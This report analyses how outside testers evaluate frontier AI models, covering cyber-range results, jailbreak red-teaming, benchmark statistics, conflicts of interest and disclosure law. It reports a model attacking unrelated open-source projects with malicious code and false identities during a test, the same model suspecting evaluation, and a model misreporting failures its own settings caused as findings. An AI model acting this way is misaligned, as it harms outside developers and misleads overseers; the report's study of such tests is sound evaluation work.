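CAISI grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the institute's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for evaluations before deployment. According to a NIST bulletin, the centre also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre under its new name. It is the industry's main contact in government for testing, and its agreements are voluntary.

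The White House added a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It announced the framework on 3 August without releasing the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A vendor that advertises a US government review therefore tells its customers very little, because they can't look up what the testers measured or what counts as a bad result.

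Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model.

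OpenAI's system card for Astra, published on 3 September, does include results from AISI. Either the policy was less uniform than the official suggested, or US testers had finished testing Astra first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American companies could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request was never a law, but after June's directive Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously.

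It is also unclear how independent the American testers are. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published on 8 November, reports that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. An administration that wants American AI companies to succeed may not welcome embarrassing test results, and testers who report to it may find such results harder to publish.

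### AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI has published much more than its American counterpart about how these models perform in attacks. Its simplest tests are 95 capture-the-flag puzzles at four levels of difficulty. AISI built the advanced ones with the security firms Irregular and Crystal Peak, and they involve tasks such as reverse engineering, breaking ciphers and writing exploits. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level.

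The next report gave a different figure for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* lists AISI's expert-level scores as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's score is higher than Mythos's score here but lower than its earlier one. All four later scores are consistent with 105 attempts, which would be five runs at each of 21 puzzles. If that is right, GPT-5.5 had three more successful attempts than Mythos, and Mythos's score fell by the equivalent of about five attempts. AISI may have rerun the model or changed the puzzles. AISI treated the gap between the two models as within the margin of error.

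The harder tests are cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", the model faces a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. It starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

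| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | When AISI's result came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not solved | After the announcement on 7 April |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | Not solved | After launch |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | After the announcement |
| GPT-5.5, second report | 3 of 10 | Not reported | After launch |

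AISI tested the first Mythos checkpoint before Anthropic gave the model to its partners, but published nothing until after the announcement. So readers couldn't have used any of these results to check either company's claims on the day it made them.

The two Mythos results differ because they come from different versions of the model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute received a newer checkpoint after its first post. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* adds that Anthropic also gave this checkpoint to its partners, so 6 of 10 better describes the model the partners were using. A score quoted for "Mythos Preview" without the version could refer to either result.

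AISI doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 went from two successes to three, and it mentions a new checkpoint only for Mythos. The later result may come from GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version that refuses less. The Decoder's caption for the chart in the second post names that version, although AISI's text refers to GPT-5.5. AISI may also have run a fresh set of ten attempts, in which case one extra success would be unremarkable.

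### What ten attempts can show

With so few attempts, the usual formula for the standard error is unreliable. For 2 successes in 10, it gives a range that begins below zero. An exact calculation avoids this. Its lower limit is the true success rate at which a model would get 2 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which it would get 2 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

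| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% to 55.6% |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| 6 | 26.2% to 87.8% |

The intervals for 2 and 3 overlap almost completely. If two equally good models each had a 25% chance of finishing the range on any attempt, their totals after ten attempts each would still differ about 79% of the time. Neither company could honestly have claimed first place from these results.

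Even the jump from 3 to 6 successes is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint probably was better, but the stronger evidence is that it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

AISI stopped at ten attempts, which is understandable given the cost of a larger test. It would need about 290 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 20% and 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. At $25 per million, Anthropic's input price for Mythos Preview, one attempt could cost $2,500 and all 290 more than $700,000, before any discount for reread text.

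The average number of steps completed gives more information from the same runs, because it counts progress in long attacks that fail near the end. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps and GPT-5.5 averaged about 22, compared with 16 for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

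That result supports a claim that the two models were far ahead of earlier ones, but it can't show which of the two is better, because the test had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, so the task lengths are also uncertain.

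### Networks without defenders

All the range results come from networks with no security staff watching for intruders and no defensive software. The model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, and it started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

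A vendor that quotes these results should say in the same sentence that the network was undefended. The evidence supports "completed a 32-step simulated attack on an undefended network" but not "can take over a corporate network." The failures need similar care. The first Mythos checkpoint got stuck among the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the industrial controls behind them.

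The best models will soon succeed so often on undefended ranges that their success rates won't distinguish them from one another. AISI recognises this and is building ranges with active monitoring and a simulated response to the intrusion.

### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

The security section of Astra's system card includes an outside assessment of hacking ability from Irregular but none from AISI. AISI's published work on Astra examined how the model behaves. One of its tests is directly relevant to security because it recreates the circumstances in which agents had recently attacked real software projects.

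AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk. In some runs Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to the exercise. It wrote malicious code, created false identities, and won the developers' trust by first making useful contributions. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

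OpenAI's own test for this kind of behaviour had found no such attacks by Astra, but AISI tried a different temptation and found a weakness. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and AISI doesn't know how much this affected its actions, so it's less clear what the model would do outside a test.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers ability. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34:

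| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were rough. The gap between the models is still far too large to be due to chance. The two models scored about the same on evasion, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol, so a buyer who wanted to simulate a stealthy intruder in an authorised test would have gained little from the upgrade.

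This is good evidence that Astra was much better than OpenAI's previous model. It can't show that Astra was the best on the market, because Irregular's report has no scores for Anthropic's or Google's models. Irregular also notes that Astra solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved, but another company's model may have solved it.

### Testing safeguards is a different job

Testers turn off a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do. To test the safeguards themselves, they need them on, in the form customers will get, and they act as users trying to get forbidden help.

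Safeguards also change quickly, often in response to the tests. The Decoder reports that AISI found a general way around GPT-5.5's protections against malicious cyber requests, and that OpenAI then updated them but AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. A vendor that cites outside safeguard testing should say whether the testers tried the released version.

OpenAI had four private organisations look for jailbreaks in Astra. A special interface showed them which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. This information helps an attacker, and ordinary customers don't get it. OpenAI judged each jailbreak first by how much forbidden help it unlocked, then by how much skill the model kept, since a jailbreak that gets past the refusals can also make the model worse at the task. To measure the loss of skill, testers ran the jailbroken model on part of ExploitBench and, if it did well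 there, on the whole benchmark.

None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which is encouraging given how much the interface revealed. But in its account of the tests, OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or say how many hours they spent, so readers can't judge how hard they tried. Fable 5's narrow jailbreak is also a reason for caution, since it came to light within days of release despite extensive testing.

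### Where pre-release testing falls short

Testers often have too little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, which was enough to run its tests but not to interpret the results conclusively. At maximum effort, Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be under evaluation. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that a low rate of bad behaviour wasn't substantial evidence either way. AISI had time for some simple tests of how well a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning, but couldn't finish the ones in which Astra works as an agent. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed both limitations in its system card, whereas a launch post that says only "tested by external experts" would leave them out.

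Outside testers may also be testing a different version from the one released. They need the model weeks before launch, when the vendor is usually still improving it. The second Mythos checkpoint shows how much results can change between versions with the same name. Early tests usually understate the released model's ability, so they are a cautious basis for marketing claims but a poor basis for deciding that the model is safe.

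Vendors can also influence what testers publish. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 and disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. AISI doesn't say in its posts on Mythos whether Anthropic could ask for changes, and Irregular doesn't say whether OpenAI could have stopped its report. Irregular also thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but a tester that depends on vendors for future access has a reason to soften its criticism.

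Readers can judge test results much better when testers publish their own account alongside the vendor's summary. OpenAI's system card lists browsers and mobile phones among the systems in which Astra found and used zero-days. Irregular reports that the browser attack it describes took place with the content sandbox, the barrier that contains a hijacked web page, switched off. This attack alone therefore wouldn't take over a browser with ordinary settings. The phone flaw let an app that could already read text messages change or delete them. Both flaws are real but less alarming than the summary suggests.

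Very few outsiders check coding claims before launch. Governments have little reason to care which model writes the best patches. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can finish, which is some evidence of coding ability but doesn't test whether a maintainer would accept the result. In the coding section of Astra's launch table, only the Artificial Analysis row clearly came from an outside source.

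Outside testing can show buyers a model's strengths along with drawbacks that a vendor's launch post would probably leave out. Ten experts at the security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it also had the source code. XBOW called the model "a major advance", but found that it wasn't the best on XBOW's benchmarks after accounting for cost. It also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money.

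### Minimum terms for outside testing

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". Its proposals concern testing under a US executive order, but the same principle applies to a launch claim that rests on the name of a respected tester. From the cases above, a reasonable minimum would be:

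- The tester gets the version that will go on sale, or repeats its most important tests on that version before the vendor quotes them.
- Both sides agree on the testing time in advance, and the tester lists whatever it couldn't finish.
- The tester publishes its own report. The vendor may ask it to remove dangerous or confidential details by a fixed deadline, but may not change the conclusions.
- The report names who paid, what access the tester had, and which safeguards were on.
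- If the vendor uses the result to claim a lead, the tester has run the main rivals under the same conditions.

Vendors have respectable reasons for offering outside testers less access, information and time. A model that can write exploits is valuable to thieves, and every outside account gives them another way to reach it. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted access even among its own staff. Some details would help attackers, so Irregular described its zero-days only in general terms and OpenAI keeps part of its safeguards report private. If a company holds back a finished model for a month, a rival may also launch a better one in the meantime.

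These reasons justify limits on access and technical detail, but not secrecy about who paid for the tests, how many days they took or which version of the model the testers used, since none of that would help an attacker. The last term on the list is the hardest to meet, because no vendor can give a tester access to a rival's restricted model. AISI could run such a comparison when several companies share their models with it, which is one reason September's request mattered outside Britain too.

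The security objections mostly don't apply to coding. A vendor could give the owners of Terminal-Bench or FrontierCode access to a model a week before launch, with the ordinary safeguards on, and let them publish the score on launch day, whatever it was. ARC Prize tested Astra before OpenAI published its launch post, which quoted the result, so the practical problems are manageable. The vendor would mainly lose the chance to leave out a score it didn't like.

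## Retesting the model after release

Once a model is on general sale, outsiders can choose their own tests and publish whatever they find. Several organisations do this for most major releases, and the quickest have results within a day or two. They test coding far more than do the government bodies and laboratories that see models before launch.

### Who retests, and how fast

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on each new model and combines the scores into a weighted average, the Intelligence Index. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists nine tests in the November version, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0. The company also publishes the average cost and time per task, which launch posts often leave out. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and by the next evening Artificial Analysis had placed it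 above GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and runs some of the benchmarks itself. On SWE-bench Verified, it normally gives every model the same simple harness. It also publishes some results from Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It published a score for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter two days after the model's launch.

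Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranks models on software, finance and other professional work. The company runs every test itself, wrote many of them, and keeps some of the tasks private.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, takes longer but documents its setup in more detail. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July.

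### Who pays the testers

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private testing, and its customers include AI companies. Vals AI counts Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily as partners in its Web Search Index, which ranks the kind of search tools they sell. Epoch AI is a non-profit funded mainly by grants, but OpenAI commissioned its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and got access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only after publishing the benchmark.

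None of this shows that anyone has bought a score. A more practical worry is that results that look independent can share a source. Cognition, which sells coding models and the Devin agent, also owns and runs FrontierCode. OpenAI and Anthropic quote FrontierCode in their launch tables, and Artificial Analysis includes it in its index. If the same model leads in all three places, the reason may be that all three use Cognition's standard for good code.

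Cognition's own model doesn't do well on the benchmark, but Cognition based the tasks on problems it met while building Devin, so they could still favour whatever suits that product. Leaderboards run by benchmark owners generally involve some conflict of interest. Terminal-Bench, for example, receives money from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Tests on fresh and private code

An outsider who reruns a public benchmark inherits its leaks and its broken tasks, so some testers write or collect new ones.

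SWE-rebench, which the cloud computing company Nebius started in 2025, automatically collects recent bug reports from GitHub. It runs every model in the same harness, several times per task, and flags results from models released after the task, since they could have trained on the fix. But software does most of the checking. People reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified and still let many bad ones through, so an automated collection probably has many too. Nebius also rents out computers for running open-weight models, so it gains when those models do well.

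Real-SWE uses code that was never public. For Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the company licensed private codebases from working businesses and set tasks from them. In one, an invoicing service has stopped charging tax, and the agent must restore it for businesses that each settle tax in a different way, some of them through an outside provider. Each model works in its own vendor's harness where there is one, since that is how most companies use it. Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, eight times each:

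| Model | Solved | Attempts out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.2% | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.8% | 23 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.8% | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23.8% | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.8% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.2% | 13 |

Ten tasks are too few to rank these models. With eight repeats, the standard error on Fable's score could still be anywhere from 5 to 15 points, and Fable leads Astra by 5 points. Even Astra's lead over Sol could come from two tasks that Astra always solves and Sol never does.

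The overall level of the scores is more informative. Astra solved 74.1% of DeepSWE but only 33.8% of Real-SWE, and the choice of ten tasks alone can't explain a difference that large. According to Specific Labs, Real-SWE's instructions are about as vague as DeepSWE's, so the private code and outside services are the more likely cause. A company with an old, complicated codebase will probably get results closer to 33.8%.

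### Vendor rankings compared with outside results

| Model | What the vendor reported | What outsiders found | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Ahead of Fable 5.1 on every coding test with a score for both | 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, against 167 for Fable 5.1 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | "A new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences" | First on Artificial Analysis's general index, record on Epoch's | Broadly |
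| GPT-6.2 Astra | "A new standard for professional work" | About level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, but short of Epoch's standard for its own staff | Partly |
| GLM-5.2 | Best open model for coding, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Probably the best open model, but far below Opus 4.8 on a private test | First half only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with American models two months old | Level with one eight months old | No |

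Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. It scored below Fable 5.1 in software engineering, where OpenAI had called it the best model to date.

OpenAI and Epoch can rank the models differently even if OpenAI's scores are right, because they picked different tests and the models are so close that the choice of tests determines which one ranks first. Cognition reports the same score for Astra on FrontierCode 1.1 as OpenAI does, 53.3%, though a match to the decimal more likely means one shared run than two independent ones.

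The general indexes disagree for the same reason. On the Vals index in early October, Astra scored 63.1%, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.9%. But Argon scored only 26.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with Astra's 42.8%, so a team buying a coding model could choose badly if it picked the top model on a general index.

Rankings can also change when the tester revises the index. OpenAI's launch table put Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra by 4.5 points on the Intelligence Index, but *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the marketing company Improvado, has them tied at 53. The most likely explanation is a new version of the index with different tests. Astra's score from Epoch has also changed, from 166 in Lee to 169 in Epoch's newsletter by November. Anyone who cites an index score should give its version or date.

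Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record, and 65 on Artificial Analysis's, where it ranked first of 74 models. Anthropic's claim therefore held up well. Artificial Analysis also found that, at maximum effort, Fable took 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of about 13 minutes, and cost $26.54 per task, the most of the 73 models with a cost figure.

GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it on Epoch's index eight days later. On GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan and colleagues scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 19.3% and Fable at 16.4%. Both models' safety classifiers block some of the tasks, so the firm also publishes a ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks. The full ranking is more useful to a buyer who needs security work, because the refusals will affect that buyer too.

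Neither result shows whether the models can do a job unsupervised. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The study appeared on the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so Epoch probably had early access to the model.

An October version of the study, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one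 try.

**GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.** CAISI tests open-weight models on its own servers, so the vendor can't adjust anything during the test. It estimates one ability score for each model and one difficulty score for each task. The chance that a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* is:

1/(1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

In a May report, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6.

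The gap was small on well-known public tests and large on private ones. DeepSeek came within five points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified (74% against 79%) but was 16 points behind on PortBench (44% against 60%), a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another language. Similarly, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench.

The Chinese companies may have trained for the public tests, but the American models also rank differently on PortBench. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on Verified, 87.1% to 81.0%, but lost to it on PortBench, 60.7% to 78.0%. On PortBench it was also barely better than Opus 4.6. PortBench must partly measure a particular skill at translating programs, which some good coding models lack.

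CAISI has an interest in the result. When CAISI published an earlier report on DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary responsible for the centre, as saying that "American AI dominates". As precautions, CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the DeepSeek results, used the developers' recommended settings, and first reproduced some of the developers' own scores. The scores it reproduced were for science and mathematics questions, though, so they don't rule out a harness that suits some models' agents better than others. CAISI's scores on Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to its prompt, harness and token limits.

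The capability tests were run with the American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, turned off. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available credit on ExploitBench, and Opus 4.8 captured 38.1%. But GLM-5.2 never refused an exploit task, and the public version of Opus has its safeguards on, so a defender without trusted access might well get more exploit work out of GLM-5.2 despite its lower score.

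The US agency NIST warns that its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 has a wider margin of error than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone, with 41 tasks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than the other two Chinese models. Maier reports that Moonshot claimed 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, above the 57.9% OpenAI had published for Astra. Artificial Analysis's first results also placed Kimi ahead of Astra. This supports Moonshot's general claim to be ahead, but Artificial Analysis's index covers much besides coding.

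### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Most of these testers still count a task as solved when the hidden tests pass. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research non-profit METR instead asked four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge each patch, meaning add it to the project. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch.

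Maintainers are strict and not always consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate would become 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points lower than the test score on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

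The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so the true rate could be from about 54% to 82%. METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. Even at 54%, the gap would be about 15 points, so the main finding seems to hold. METR also found that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but that result disappears if one counts only the models that led at release.

Some rejections were about style or project conventions. Others were for patches that broke something else or didn't fix the bug, even though they passed every hidden test. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, which test scores alone would not have shown.

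The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models are also more than a year old, and the projects' standards may change as agents write more of the code. The study is good evidence that a test score overstates how much finished work a buyer gets, but the figure of one half may not apply to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

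FrontierCode's maintainers set their criteria in advance. This avoids METR's problem of reviewers who disagree from day to day, but it ties the criteria to one maintainer's taste. Acceptance by a project is also an imperfect standard. While checking its tasks, Cognition found a security hole in a solution that one of the projects had adopted.

An even harder test is whether a client would pay for the result. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, from architecture and video to web apps, and human judges compare the work with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark came out, the best agent did so on 2.5%. Some of the rise is due to the better harnesses used with the newer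 models.

### Arena voting

In an arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with much the same formula as CAISI's, using the other model's rating in place of the task's difficulty. A 10-point lead means voters prefer the leading model only 51.4% of the time. Because visitors bring their own requests, models have no fixed set of answers to memorise. But visitors judge the answers in a minute or two, without having to maintain the code afterwards.

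In April 2025, Meta took second place on LMArena, the best-known site, with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation. The version it released ranked far lower. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 launch. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating, the highest rating will be about two standard errors too high by luck alone. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, which they could use for training, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

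Several employees of Cohere, which sells competing models, co-wrote the paper. LMArena disputed some of its calculations and pointed out that any developer could test models before release. Still, LMArena had already tightened its rules after the Llama episode, and it acknowledged that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised.

LMArena has since become a company that sells evaluations, so some of the developers it ranks may also be its customers. It has also added a ranking for agents, which suits programming better than the original chat format. According to Improvado, Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra in the agent ranking, but their margins of error overlapped. Arena results are reasonable evidence of which model people like using, but they should count for much less than tests that run the code when judging whether a model writes correct code.

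### What outsiders can't retest

Outsiders can't rerun internal benchmarks, and few can get access to a restricted model. CAISI did get access to Mythos Preview, and found it well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits (57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench) but behind on hacking puzzles (65.6% to 70.5%).

A product's score can also change while the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with its default fallback, so the score of 65 could rise or fall if Anthropic changed the fallback model or the classifiers.

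Even open-weight models can vary between hosts, which often compress them to save memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an eight-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. Customers of other hosts may get slightly different results.

Testers also change how they test. When Epoch upgraded its harness in February, it reran only the key models. If a vendor withdraws an older model before such an upgrade, nobody can rerun it to get a comparable score.

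### A buyer's own test

A company with its own code can run a test that no vendor has seen. The following procedure needs a few days of engineers' time:

1. Collect about 50 recent jobs from your own repositories, in roughly the mix you expect to give the model. Write each request as you would to a colleague, and hide the real solution and all later history.
2. Pick two or three models. Before the first run, fix the harness, instructions, effort level, time limit and network access, and write down the exact model versions.
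3. Run every model three times on every job. Use your automatic tests on all the results to see how much each model varies.
4. For each job and model, give reviewers one attempt chosen at random, without the model's name. Mix in some changes that your own staff wrote, to find out how strict the reviewers are. Ask only whether they would merge it, and record how long each review takes.
5. Calculate the cost per accepted result. Keep ten of the jobs to rerun when the vendor updates the model.

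A test of 50 jobs will detect only large differences between models. If two models disagree on 30% of jobs, about 55 jobs give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point lead. If they disagree on 20% of jobs, it takes about 155 jobs to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point lead.

Published prices are a poor substitute for step 5. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two comparisons that reached opposite conclusions about which model was cheaper, and attributes this to differences in prompts, effort, caching and harness. The buyer's figure should include failed attempts and the reviewers' time:

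cost per accepted result = (model cost per attempt + review cost per attempt) / share accepted

Suppose model A costs $7 per attempt and reviewers accept 60% of its work, while model B costs $2 per attempt and reviewers accept 50%. If each review takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour, it adds $30 to each attempt. Model A is then cheaper per accepted result, at about $62 compared with $64 for model B. If each review takes only five minutes, model B is cheaper, at $19 compared with about $24.

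On 50 jobs, however, the difference between 60% and 50% is too small to show which model is better. If the two are equally good, B is cheaper no matter how long the reviews take, so the buyer should test both on more jobs before paying extra for A.

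## Meeting the rules on what a vendor must disclose and may claim

Two kinds of law apply to what a vendor publishes at launch. New AI safety laws require documents about catastrophic risk and punish false statements about it. Advertising law, which is much older, covers anything a company says to sell a product, including a claim that its model is the best at programming.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the vendor needs at launch | Does it cover a coding score? |
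|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A public report, with risk summaries from large developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Similar disclosures | No |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Technical documents, and risk evaluations for the most powerful models | Only in documents for regulators and business customers |
| US advertising law | In force | Evidence for every objective claim | Yes |
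| EU comparative advertising rules | In force | A comparison that readers can verify | Yes |

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties.

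A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing all this meets the requirement. The law doesn't require benchmark scores, so a vendor could comply without publishing any coding results.

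"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to a testing institute is therefore not deployment. Giving it to fifty companies so that they can search their own code for flaws probably is, even if nobody else can buy it. The law is less clear about what counts as a substantial modification, because it leaves each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a retrained version of Sol, before its system card was ready. Whether the card was late depends on whether the extra training and fewer refusals made GPT-5.6-Cyber a substantially modified model, and on what the Sol card already covered.

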